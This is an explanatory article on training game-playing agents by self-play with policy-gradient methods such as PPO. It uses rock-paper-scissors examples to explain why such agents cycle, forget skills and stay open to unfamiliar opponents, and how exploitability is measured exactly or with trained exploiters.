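# Self-play training of game-playing agents with policy gradients, and the risk from unknown opponents

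## What is self-play training with a policy-gradient learner?

Self-play trains a program to play a competitive game by having it play against its own current policy or an earlier version of it. A policy-gradient method directly adjusts a policy's parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. A common choice is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 through self-play with a policy-gradient method and beat the reigning world champions in April 2019. An agent trained this way can still lose to an opponent whose style it never met in training.

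### The terms, in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors can illustrate most of the concepts in self-play training. A *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Rock-paper-scissors has only one situation, so a policy is three numbers, such as 50% for rock, 30% for paper and 20% for scissors. In larger games a neural network computes the probabilities. OpenAI Five's network had about 159 million parameters and took as input the history of everything a player could observe. The *return* is the sum of the rewards an agent collects over a game, here +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Many systems also discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The game is *zero-sum* because one player's gain is the other's loss.

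Game theorists also sort games by what the players know. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a game of *perfect information* as one in which players move one at a time and each knows the full state and history of play. Go fits this definition, but poker doesn't because players hold private cards. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't fit either, because both players move at once. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) counts simultaneous moves as *imperfect information* because neither player knows the other's choice when making their own.

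The *best response* to a given opponent is the policy that earns the most against it. Against the 50/30/20 agent, rock beats scissors 20% of the time and loses to paper 30% of the time, for an average of −0.1 per round. Paper averages +0.3 and scissors −0.2, so the best response is to play paper every time. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing policy alone. In the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action a third of the time, and every possible reply averages 0.

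In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that plays an equilibrium policy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, provided the players take each seat equally often. Researchers therefore measure an agent's distance from equilibrium by its exploitability, the amount a best response would win from it, averaged over both seats. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock is as exploitable as possible. Rudolph and colleagues point out that some value-based methods, which estimate each action's value and choose the highest, can express only deterministic policies like that one. A policy-gradient learner can represent the equilibrium mixture of actions, but this does not imply that training will find it.

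### The training loop

Charlesworth (2018), in *Application of Self-Play Reinforcement Learning to a Four-Player Game of Imperfect Information*, gives a small and complete example. The game is Big 2, a card game in which players race to empty their hands. The loop has four steps:

1. Four copies of the current network, which starts with random parameters, play one another. The program runs 48 games in parallel for 20 steps, which yields a batch of 960 recorded decisions.
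2. For each decision, the program estimates the *advantage* of the chosen action: how much better or worse it was than the policy's usual play in that situation.
3. The program adjusts the network's parameters so that actions with positive advantages become more likely and actions with negative advantages less likely, and it passes over the same batch several times.
4. The updated network takes over all four seats and plays a fresh batch.

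Charlesworth repeated this 156,250 times, which took about 3 million games and roughly two days on one PC. The trained agent outplayed most of the amateurs who faced it.

Larger systems run the same loop with more hardware. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) applies it to a real-time strategy game in which two armies fight over a partly hidden grid. Each iteration ran 512 games for 512 turns on each graphics processor. One network controlled both sides and learned from both, so each processor produced 524,288 decisions per iteration. Training took seven days on four processors. The opponent was always the current network, whereas OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against the latest policy and 20% against older ones, a simple case of drawing opponents from a pool.

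Most of the subtlety in the loop is in step 2. Write $V(s)$ for the *value* of a situation, the return the policy can expect from there on, and $Q(s,a)$ for the same expectation once the agent has committed to action $a$. The advantage is the difference, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. When the 50/30/20 agent plays its own copy, its value is 0, since neither side has an edge, and the true advantages are the three averages worked out above: −0.1 for rock, +0.3 for paper, −0.2 for scissors. The program does not know these numbers. It sees single rounds. If paper happens to meet rock, the estimated advantage is +1; if paper meets scissors, it is −1. Only over a large batch do the estimates for paper average out near +0.3, and the update then shifts probability towards paper. In symbols, the program estimates the direction of improvement as

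$$g \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where $i$ runs over the $N$ recorded decisions in the batch, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ for the probability the policy gives to the action it took in decision $i$, and $\hat A_i$ for the estimated advantage of that action. Each recorded action pulls its own probability up or down in proportion to its estimated advantage.

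In a game with many moves the program must also decide how much of the final result to credit to an early move. The usual tool is generalized advantage estimation, from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. A second output of the network estimates $V$, and the program computes at each step the surprise

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

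which is the reward just received plus the change in prospects. The advantage estimate adds up the surprises from that step onward, with weights that shrink by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ per step: $\hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l}$.

Suppose two equal players play rock-paper-scissors until one has won two rounds, with a reward of +1 or −1 only at the end and no discounting. At 0–0 the value is 0. At 1–0 the leader wins the match three times in four, so the value is +0.5. If the agent wins the first round and loses the next two, the surprises are +0.5, −0.5 and −1. With $\lambda = 0$ the first move gets an advantage of +0.5, which is reasonable for a round the agent won but depends entirely on the estimate of $V$ being right. With $\lambda = 1$ it gets −1, the match result, which doesn't require an accurate $V$ but counts the later losses against the first move. Designers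 choose a value in between. Straka and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.9$, which gives about −0.76 in this match, and OpenAI Five used 0.95.

### What PPO adds

A batch of games is expensive, so one would like to take many optimisation steps on it. Schulman and colleagues report that doing this with the plain policy gradient often leads to destructively large updates. The estimates describe the policy that played the games, and they lose their meaning as the new policy moves away from it. PPO tracks the distance with a ratio for each recorded decision,

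$$\rho_i = \frac{\text{probability of } a_i \text{ under the updated policy}}{\text{probability of } a_i \text{ when the game was played}},$$

which equals 1 before the update starts. If the update raises paper from 30% to 45%, the ratio for paper is 1.5. PPO then maximises the *clipped objective*

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\left(\rho_i \hat A_i,\ \bar\rho_i \hat A_i\right).$$

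Here $\bar\rho_i$ is the clipped ratio. It equals $\rho_i$ when $\rho_i$ is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise it equals the nearer limit. With the common setting $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Take the round in which paper met rock, with an estimated advantage of +1, and let the ratio stand at 1.5. The unclipped term is 1.5, the clipped term is 1.2, and the minimum is 1.2. Raising the probability of paper still further leaves the objective at 1.2, so this sample gives no further push. Now take the round in which paper met scissors, with an advantage of −1 and the same ratio. The unclipped term is −1.5, the clipped term is −1.2, and the minimum is −1.5. This value does depend on the ratio, and lowering the probability of paper improves it, so the push remains. The update has moved towards an action that this sample scored badly, and the objective keeps pulling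 it back. Ratios that have fallen too low follow the same logic:

| Estimated advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Push on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | downward |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | upward |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |

*Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that clipping only approximates a true constraint on the size of the update, because it works by removing the incentive to push the ratio outside the limits. The same network computes the probabilities for all situations, so training on other samples can still move a given ratio past 1.2.

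In practice the approximation works well. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, against 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. The best alternative, a penalty on the distance between the old and new policies, averaged 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy. These were single-agent tasks, so the scores are evidence that clipping steadies learning, but they don't measure how the resulting policy copes with an opponent.

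Two more terms complete the objective:

$$L = L^{\text{CLIP}} - \frac{c_1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(V_\theta(s_i) - V_i^{\text{targ}}\right)^2 + \frac{c_2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S[\pi_\theta](s_i).$$

The first addition is the *value loss*, which trains the network's estimate of $V$ towards a target computed from the games just played. The next batch's advantage estimates depend on that estimate of $V$. The second is the *entropy bonus*, a reward for keeping choices random. Entropy is $S = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$. In rock-paper-scissors, it is about 1.10 for an agent that plays each action a third of the time, 1.03 for the 50/30/20 agent, and 0 for an agent that always plays rock.

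Schulman and colleagues included the bonus to keep the agent exploring. Straka and colleagues use it in self-play for a further reason, to stop the policy from collapsing too early onto narrow strategies while its opponent, which is itself, keeps changing. Their coefficient $c_2$ starts at 0.05 and decays slowly, with a floor of 0.001, so the push towards randomness is strongest early in training. The bonus rewards randomness whether or not it improves play. The most random policy is the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors but not in most games, where a large bonus pulls the agent away from good play as well as from predictable play.

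### The opponent as part of the environment

PPO was designed for a single agent in an environment whose rules stay put, and it may seem odd that it applies to a contest at all. It applies because a fixed opponent can be absorbed into the environment. Let $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$ be the probability that the game moves from situation $s$ to $s'$ when the agent plays $a$ and the opponent plays $b$. If the opponent follows a fixed policy $\pi_{\text{opp}}$, one can average over its actions:

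$$\tilde P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_{\text{opp}}(b \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a, b).$$

The same averaging applies to the reward. The opponent no longer appears in the notation, which leaves an ordinary single-agent problem. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that any single-agent method then applies. In rock-paper-scissors, playing a fixed opponent that chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20% is equivalent to playing a slot machine with three levers, whose average rewards are −0.1 for rock, +0.3 for paper and −0.2 for scissors. The learner has to find the paper lever. If the game has hidden information, the learner still cannot see everything, but the problem is fixed.

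In self-play, the average payoff of each move changes as the agent learns. Suppose that after a few updates the agent plays rock 40%, paper 45% and scissors 15%. Its opponent now does the same, so the averages become −0.30 for rock, +0.25 for paper and +0.05 for scissors. Scissors was previously the worst choice and now has a slightly positive average. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which trains simulated robots to box and wrestle, describes self-play as a repeated change of the single-agent problem while the opponent's policy evolves. When the opponent is always the latest policy, each update takes a small step towards solving the current problem and also changes that problem.

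The proven guarantees for single-agent methods assume an environment that does not change in this way, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) warns that they no longer hold once the other players learn too. The agent's own score does little to reveal problems, because in a symmetric zero-sum game a policy's average return against an exact copy of itself is 0 throughout training, however well it plays.

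### Why designers use it anyway

One advantage of self-play is that it needs no human games to learn from. An earlier Generals.io agent, built by two of the same researchers, began by imitating expert replays and received hand-designed intermediate rewards. The 2026 agent started from random parameters, received only +1 or −1 at the end of a game, and reached first place on the game's public ladder. Agents trained without human games can still rely on human knowledge. OpenAI Five's designers used their knowledge of Dota 2 to write a reward function that gave credit for things like collecting resources, and they scripted some decisions, including the order in which heroes buy items.

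Self-play also gives the agent an opponent of the right strength at every stage of training. A beginner learns little from an opponent who always wins or always loses. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) argue that agents of comparable strength always set each other a suitable challenge, and that the environment in effect grows more complex as the agents improve. They used PPO to train simulated four-legged "ants" and humanoids in simple contests such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The agents learned to tackle, duck, block and fool their opponents, though the reward had no term for any of these behaviours.

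Even when opponents are evenly matched, wins can be rare at the start of training. Two humanoids that cannot stand will almost never produce a proper win, so Bansal and colleagues rewarded basic movement for the first 10–15% of training and then phased that reward out. Straka and colleagues addressed the same problem by first placing the two bases 2 to 6 cells apart, close enough for random play to sometimes produce a win, and then widening the gap in stages.

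### How AlphaZero-style training differs

Many readers will know self-play from AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go. It also learns by playing itself, but from a different signal. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, use a network that takes a board position and outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an expected result $v$. Before each move the program runs a *tree search*: it plays out many possible continuations from the current position, guided by the network, and counts how often it explored each move. The counts give a second set of probabilities, $\mathbf{m}$, which usually reflect better judgement than the network's first guess because they rest on looking ahead. The search chooses the moves for both sides, and when the game ends with result $z$ the program adjusts the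 network to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \mathbf{m}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term trains the network to predict the result, the second trains it to match the search's move probabilities, and the third keeps the parameters small. The loss does not use an advantage. PPO makes a move more likely when games in which the learner played it went better than expected, whereas AlphaZero trains its network to favor the moves that the search favored.

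During a match, a PPO agent such as Charlesworth's picks each move from the network's output alone, while AlphaZero keeps searching, at about 80,000 positions per second in chess. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. The search needs an exact simulator of the game and, in this form, a view of the whole position, so it suits chess far better than poker. Because the two kinds of agent learn from different signals and choose moves differently, a weakness found in a search-trained Go program may not appear in a PPO agent, and vice versa.

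Some recent systems fall between the two styles. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that trained by self-play for Stratego, a board game with a very large amount of hidden information, and also used search during play.

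## Why can an agent that beats itself lose to a stranger?

Self-play tests a policy only against itself and its earlier versions, and the policy can be weak against a new opponent for three separate reasons. It can cycle through strategies and start losing to styles it used to beat. It can lack practice in situations that almost never arise in its own games. Its training objective may also not reward learning to counter styles that its copies don't use, however long it trains.

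### Going round in circles

Take again the 50/30/20 agent, whose three actions average −0.1, +0.3 and −0.2 against a copy of itself. A simple learning rule, the *multiplicative weights update*, multiplies the probability $p_i$ of each action by an exponential of its payoff $u_i$ and then rescales:

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,e^{\eta u_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta u_j}.$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how far one update moves the policy. The rule is closely related to PPO, because it gives exactly the policy that maximises expected payoff minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. With $\eta = 1$, the new probabilities are about 0.443 for rock, 0.397 for paper and 0.160 for scissors. The agent has shifted towards paper and now earns about 0.04 per round against its old policy.

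It has also moved away from the equilibrium. One way to see this is to multiply the three probabilities together. The product is largest at the equilibrium, where it is 0.0370, and it falls to zero if any action disappears. The update lowers it from 0.0300 to 0.0282. Repeating the update gives the following:

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product | Best response and its average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
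| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.0300 | paper, +0.30 |
| 1 | 44.3% | 39.7% | 16.0% | 0.0282 | paper, +0.28 |
| 3 | 22.9% | 60.0% | 17.1% | 0.0235 | scissors, +0.37 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 11.8% | 75.7% | 0.0112 | rock, +0.64 |
| 11 | 62.2% | 2.6% | 35.2% | 0.0058 | rock, +0.33 |

The agent's most likely action cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, and the swings get wider. Every version beats the one before it, but after eight updates the agent loses about 0.13 per round to its starting version.

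The product of the three action probabilities falls from any starting mixture of all three actions except the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors the three payoffs always sum to zero, so the exponentials cancel in the product and only the rescaling remains, which divides the product by $Z^3$. $Z$ is greater than 1 because the policy's average payoff against itself is zero and the exponential function curves upwards. A smaller step size slows the drift but cannot reverse it.

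Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, generalize this example. They cite two earlier proofs that when both players of a zero-sum game learn by multiplicative weights, play moves steadily further from any equilibrium that uses every action. They then prove that the learning is chaotic. Tiny differences in the players' starting preferences grow exponentially, so knowing the starting point approximately is not enough to predict the policy much later. The result also holds for a wider family of learning rules and for slowly shrinking step sizes.

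The average of all the policies over time still approaches an equilibrium. This helps only if the designer deploys the average, and designers usually deploy the last policy.

The theorem does not cover PPO with a neural network and noisy samples, but Rudolph and colleagues draw on the theorem when they write that policy-gradient methods in self-play generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically, although regularisation can damp this. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) observed the cycling directly in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*. They trained PPO on ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors in which the agent remembers the last three rounds. The opponent was always the current policy, and the objective included a small entropy bonus. They saved 100 versions of the policy over 12,800 games and played every version against every other. If training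 made steady progress, each version would beat all the older ones. Each did tend to beat its immediate predecessor, but almost all alternated between winning and losing against versions further away. The win rates are noisy because they come from a single training run with 30 games per pairing, but Hernandez and colleagues report that other runs looked similar.

### Ratings and cycles

Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case of a *non-transitive* game, one in which A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Most games mix cycles of this kind with ordinary differences in skill. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, show how to separate the two. Let $\phi(v,w)$ be the average result of agent $v$ against agent $w$. Then

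$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w) + c(v,w),$$

where $f(v)$ is a rating, equal to $v$'s average result against the whole set of agents, and $c$ is what the ratings leave unexplained. The leftover part is purely cyclic: for every agent, its gains against some opponents exactly cancel its losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every symmetric zero-sum game splits in this way.

A made-up example with three agents shows what the cyclic part can do. Each row gives one agent's average results:

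| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| B | −0.7 | 0 | +0.7 | 0 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.2 |

On ratings alone, A should beat C by 0.4. But the cyclic part favours C by 0.5, so C, the lowest-rated agent, beats A, the highest-rated. A learner that always moves to whatever beats its latest version would go from C to B to A and back to C.

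If the cyclic part is zero, an agent that improves against its latest version has raised its rating, and so has improved against everyone. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on this assumption.

The ratings also depend on which agents one includes. Someone who has watched only rock and paper would conclude that rock is the worse choice. Balduzzi and colleagues note that an agent that looks inferior may always turn out to belong to a cycle that nobody has fully observed, and a stranger may be the missing member of that cycle, as scissors is here.

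### Situations that self-play rarely reaches

Even in a game without cycles, an agent can be unprepared for some situations, because it learns only from those that arise in its own games. Suppose a situation arises only after the opponent has made seven unusual moves, and the agent's copy makes each of them one time in ten. The situation then comes up about once in ten million games. The agent would meet it about ten times in a hundred million training games, and probably never in the 3 million games Charlesworth used to train for Big 2. A stranger who likes those moves can bring it about in every game.

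A policy-gradient learner learns very little from a situation it visits only ten times. PPO averages over all the decisions in a batch, so each situation's weight is proportional to how often it occurs. The learner must also try the right action to discover that it works. If the policy gives that action a probability of 1%, the chance of trying it even once in ten visits is under 10%. The learner's estimate of the situation's value is also likely to be poor, because it is based on so few visits.

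In a situation it has never seen, the network still outputs probabilities based on what it learned elsewhere. This often works well, and Rudolph and colleagues observe that success in large games requires a policy that is strong in a vast number of situations it has not visited. But training has not checked these outputs, and the agent's results against its copies will not show which of them are wrong.

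The number of possible opponents is a poor measure of the risk from an unknown one. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, count more than $10^{567}$ deterministic strategies for Tic-Tac-Toe, though the game has only a few thousand positions. No agent could meet all those opponents, but it doesn't need to, because a player who knows a good move for every position is safe against all of them. The opponent's habits matter more in games with hidden information. A large bet in poker suggests a strong hand from one player and a bluff from another, so an agent can misjudge a situation that looks familiar.

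An agent can also lose skills it once had. The same network handles every situation, so an update based on current games also changes how the agent would act in situations that no longer occur. If the change is harmful, no game corrects it. Berner and colleagues call one form of this *strategy collapse*: the agent forgets how to play against a wide variety of opponents because a narrow set of strategies is enough to beat its last version. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) links the forgetting of earlier opponents to cycling, and *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes self-play as well known for forgetting and for overfitting to a single opponent.

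Hernandez and colleagues found a clear example in a second experiment, where the PPO agent trained against versions from the more recent half of its own history. It tended to beat those versions but lost to slightly older ones, which had recently dropped out of its training.

In *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026), two PPO agents with separate networks trained against each other in a small game where players paint and lock tiles on a 10×10 grid. After 8,000 training games, one agent won 73.5% of its games against an opponent that moved at random; after 12,000, it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout, so the decline was not visible in the training statistics. In another run, where the network's inputs were not rescaled, the agent was winning 97–100% of its recent training games by game 8,400, but it later won only 12.6% against the random player.

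Singh's explanation is that the two agents adapted so closely to each other that they reached a Nash equilibrium between two specialised policies. This can't be an equilibrium if only winning and losing count, because an equilibrium policy would at least break even against any opponent, including a random player. The reward may be part of the explanation, since agents also earned it for each new tile they locked, whether or not this helped them win. The fall from 73.5% to 21.6% comes from one run of one small game. It shows that a collapse can happen without any sign in the self-play results, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in larger systems.

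### No reward for preparing

More games would help with rare situations, but not when the objective itself favours a narrow style. Suppose a player in a strategy game can launch an all-out attack in the opening minutes. Guarding against it lowers the agent's win rate by 1 percentage point in ordinary games and raises it by 60 points in games where the attack comes. Guarding therefore improves the overall win rate only if the attack comes in more than about 1.6% of games. If the agent's copies attack in 0.1% of games, the policy with the highest expected win rate does not guard against the attack. Even an agent with unlimited data and perfect estimates would choose that policy, and would then lose badly to a stranger who attacks every time.

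If the copies never attack, a good defence and a bad one score the same on the training objective. An early version of the agent may have punished the attack so well that its copies stopped attacking. After that, nothing rewarded the agent for keeping the defence.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play* that self-play agents have a limited style and tend to get stuck in local optima because they are trained to maximise expected wins against current or past copies of themselves. Drawing opponents from the agent's own history adds some variety, but the same algorithm with the same goal produced all of them. This does not mean that every self-play agent ends up narrow, since an agent has to learn many responses in a game where its copies have reason to try many plans.

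Self-play can also produce an agent that handles a much wider range of opponents than training against one fixed program does. Orsula (2024), in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to control a simulated robot arm in air hockey, using the same settings except for their opponents. One played only against a fixed program supplied by a competition's organisers. The other played against a pool of up to 25 opponents, which began with the same program and grew to include frozen copies of the agent itself.

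| Match | Average score |
|---|---|
| Fixed-opponent agent against the supplied program | 14.5 to 0.1 |
| Self-play agent against the supplied program | 6.1 to 0.2 |
| Self-play agent against fixed-opponent agent | 14.3 to 0.7 |

The fixed-opponent agent was much better at beating the program it had trained on, but it could barely compete with the self-play agent, even though neither had trained against the other. Orsula used DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a model of the game and trains on imagined play, so the scores are not a direct test of PPO, and they compare only one pair of agents. Still, the gap is very large, and it fits the argument about objectives: an agent prepares for the opponents that affect its training score, and past copies of a learning agent vary more than a single fixed program does.

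### Does more skill solve the problem?

Enough training might remove cycles and gaps, if they are faults of mediocre players. The best support for this idea comes from Czarnecki and colleagues, who propose that the strategies of most games people enjoy form a shape like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how much cycling there is among strategies of similar skill. The shape is narrow at the bottom because losing to everyone takes some skill, so few strategies do it. It is wide in the middle, where a huge number of styles beat one another in cycles. It narrows again near the top because very strong players leave few openings for a special style to exploit.

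Cycles among strategies of intermediate skill can be very long. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, even though both players see the whole board. In the strategies they construct, each player uses its opening stones as a code to announce which strategy it is following. Both players then look up the winner in a shared table, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. No sensible player would use these strategies, so the proof shows that the rules of Go allow very long cycles but gives little evidence about how often real opponents form them.

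To see the shape in practice, Czarnecki and colleagues sampled about 1,000 players in each of several games, mostly by varying how far ahead a search program looked. They then sorted the players into layers. The top layer contains the players used in an equilibrium over the whole sample. Removing these players and repeating the calculation gives the next layer, and so on. A large layer indicates many styles of play with no single best choice among them. In the real games they tested, the layers were largest at medium skill and shrank towards the top.

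Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, objected that programs may not play like people, and repeated the analysis on more than a billion human chess games from two websites. They found the same shape, with cycling strongest at ratings of about 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and weaker at higher ratings. *JiangJun* (2023) found the same pattern among human players of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess.

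This is good evidence that cycling usually declines with skill, but for several reasons, that decline doesn't make a strong self-play agent safe against strangers.

The layers do not narrow to a single strategy at the highest level of play. Even on a 3×3 Go board, Czarnecki and colleagues found that the strongest strategies they sampled still formed layers with more than one member. In some games the layers don't narrow at all. In Blotto, where players secretly divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields, the layers keep growing as play improves, because a good player has to randomize among more and more allocations.

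A learner also has to get through the wide part. In simulations on the sampled strategies, Czarnecki and colleagues had a learner repeatedly move to a strategy that beat its current set of opponents. When the set was too small, the learner cycled among strategies in every real game. They deliberately made the test hard by always choosing the weakest strategy that counted as an improvement, so a real learner may do better.

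The most important limit is that the samples contain only search programs and human players who were trying to play well in general. Someone who sets out to beat one particular agent can instead look for a situation where that agent plays badly. An agent may play superbly in every position its usual opponents reach and still play badly in a position they avoid. Its rating would place it high on the spinning top, although a policy that truly belonged there would have no such weakness.

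Czarnecki and colleagues mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, whose designers trained special opponents to find its weaknesses. They suggest that cycles may affect learning algorithms more than people, because an algorithm can meet its training goal with a strategy that is otherwise very weak. Go programs far stronger than any human also have blind spots.

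## How can one measure what an unknown opponent could do to an agent?

Nobody can test an agent against every possible opponent, but in a two-player zero-sum game the agent's exploitability limits what any of them could win. For small games, a program can calculate exploitability exactly. For large ones, researchers train an opponent to attack the agent, and its winnings give a minimum estimate of exploitability.

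### The formula, and what zero guarantees

Let $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be the average result for the player in the first seat when that player follows $\pi_1$ and the other follows $\pi_2$. The agent being tested has a policy for each seat. Rudolph and colleagues define its exploitability as

$$\text{expl}(\pi) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}.$$

In the first term, the best response takes the first seat and maximizes $J$, and in the second, it takes the other seat and minimizes $J$. Against the 50/30/20 rock-paper-scissors agent, constant paper earns 0.3 from either seat, so the first term is 0.3, the second is −0.3, and the exploitability is (0.3 + 0.3)/2 = 0.3. An agent that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1.

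If an agent has zero exploitability, no opponent can do better than tie with it on average over both seats. The averaging matters in games that favour one seat. In 3×3 Dark Hex, described below, the first player can always win. A perfect agent may therefore lose every game from the second seat, but its exploitability is still (1 − 1)/2 = 0. In a game without draws where a win counts +1 and a loss −1, an exploitability of 0.05 means that no opponent can win more than 52.5% of its games over both seats.

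The equilibrium guarantee only limits an agent's losses. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium policy only ties on average, even against an opponent that always plays rock. The guarantee also fails with three or more players, because two opponents can together hurt an agent that plays its part of an equilibrium.

### Exact values for five games

To find a best response exactly, a program works backwards from the end of the game and picks the best action at each decision. In a game with hidden information, the best response can't depend on the opponent's hand, so the program has to pick one action for each *information state*, meaning everything a player has seen and done so far. It must weigh each hidden possibility by how often the agent's own policy leads there.

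Exact values are rare because the calculation has to cover the whole game. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Approximate Exploitability* as barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about $10^{14}$ decision points. No-limit hold'em has about $10^{160}$. Most researchers who reported exact values did so for tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 information states.

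Rudolph and colleagues released software that handles five games with 6 to 27 million information states. One is Liar's Dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice. The players then take turns making rising claims about how many of the four dice show a given face, until one of them challenges the last claim. The other four are two versions each of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, board games in which neither player sees the other's moves. Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe otherwise follows the rules of ordinary Tic-Tac-Toe, and in Dark Hex each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a small board of hexagons. In one version of each game, a player who tries an occupied cell picks another one, and in the "abrupt" version the player loses the turn.

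| Game | Information states | Full game states | First player's average result at equilibrium | Time for a best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.24 billion | 0.02 | 11 s |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 19.1 billion | 1.00 | 47 s |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 29.3 billion | 0.38 | 47 s |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 19.9 billion | 0.67 | 27 s |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 27.1 billion | 0.55 | 27 s |

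These times come from a machine with a 24-core processor and 256 GB of memory. On the same machine, OpenSpiel, the standard library for such research, ran out of memory on all five games.

The software saves its effort by separating the two players' contributions. The probability of reaching a given ending is a product of three things: the first player's choices, the second player's choices and chance. For each player, the software lists every sequence of actions that the player could take and records the product of that player's own probabilities along it. This gives two vectors, $x$ and $y$, and the average result becomes

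$$J = x^{\top} A\, y,$$

where the matrix $A$ holds the payoffs, weighted by chance. If the agent sits in the second seat, $y$ is fixed, and $Ay$ gives the worth of each of the opponent's action sequences. One backward pass over the opponent's information states then picks the best action at each. This representation is roughly 1,000 times more compact than the full game tree. The matrix is still too big to store, so the software generates its entries as it needs them and divides the work among processor cores according to the first two moves.

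Rudolph and colleagues could get exact exploitability values in under two minutes, which let them score 7,000 training runs. Among these runs, PPO and similar policy-gradient methods were the least exploitable. But the largest of the games has a board of only nine cells, and no comparable calculation exists for Dota 2, Generals.io or full-sized Go.

### Training an exploiter

In larger games, the usual substitute is to freeze the target agent, so that it stops learning, and train an *exploiter* against it. The exploiter can be trained with any single-agent method, because a fixed opponent is just part of the environment. The measurement is the exploiter's win rate against the frozen agent.

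Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, apply this protocol to the video game Street Fighter II. They fix the trained agent on one side of the screen and train a PPO learner on the other until it stops improving. They recommend using the same exploiter, with the same settings, for every agent being compared. In an even contest without draws, no exploiter could have an expected win rate above 50% against an unexploitable agent. In such a contest, a win rate of $w$ corresponds to an average result of $2w - 1$. The exploiters beat every agent that Li and colleagues tested, including the highest-rated one from each training method.

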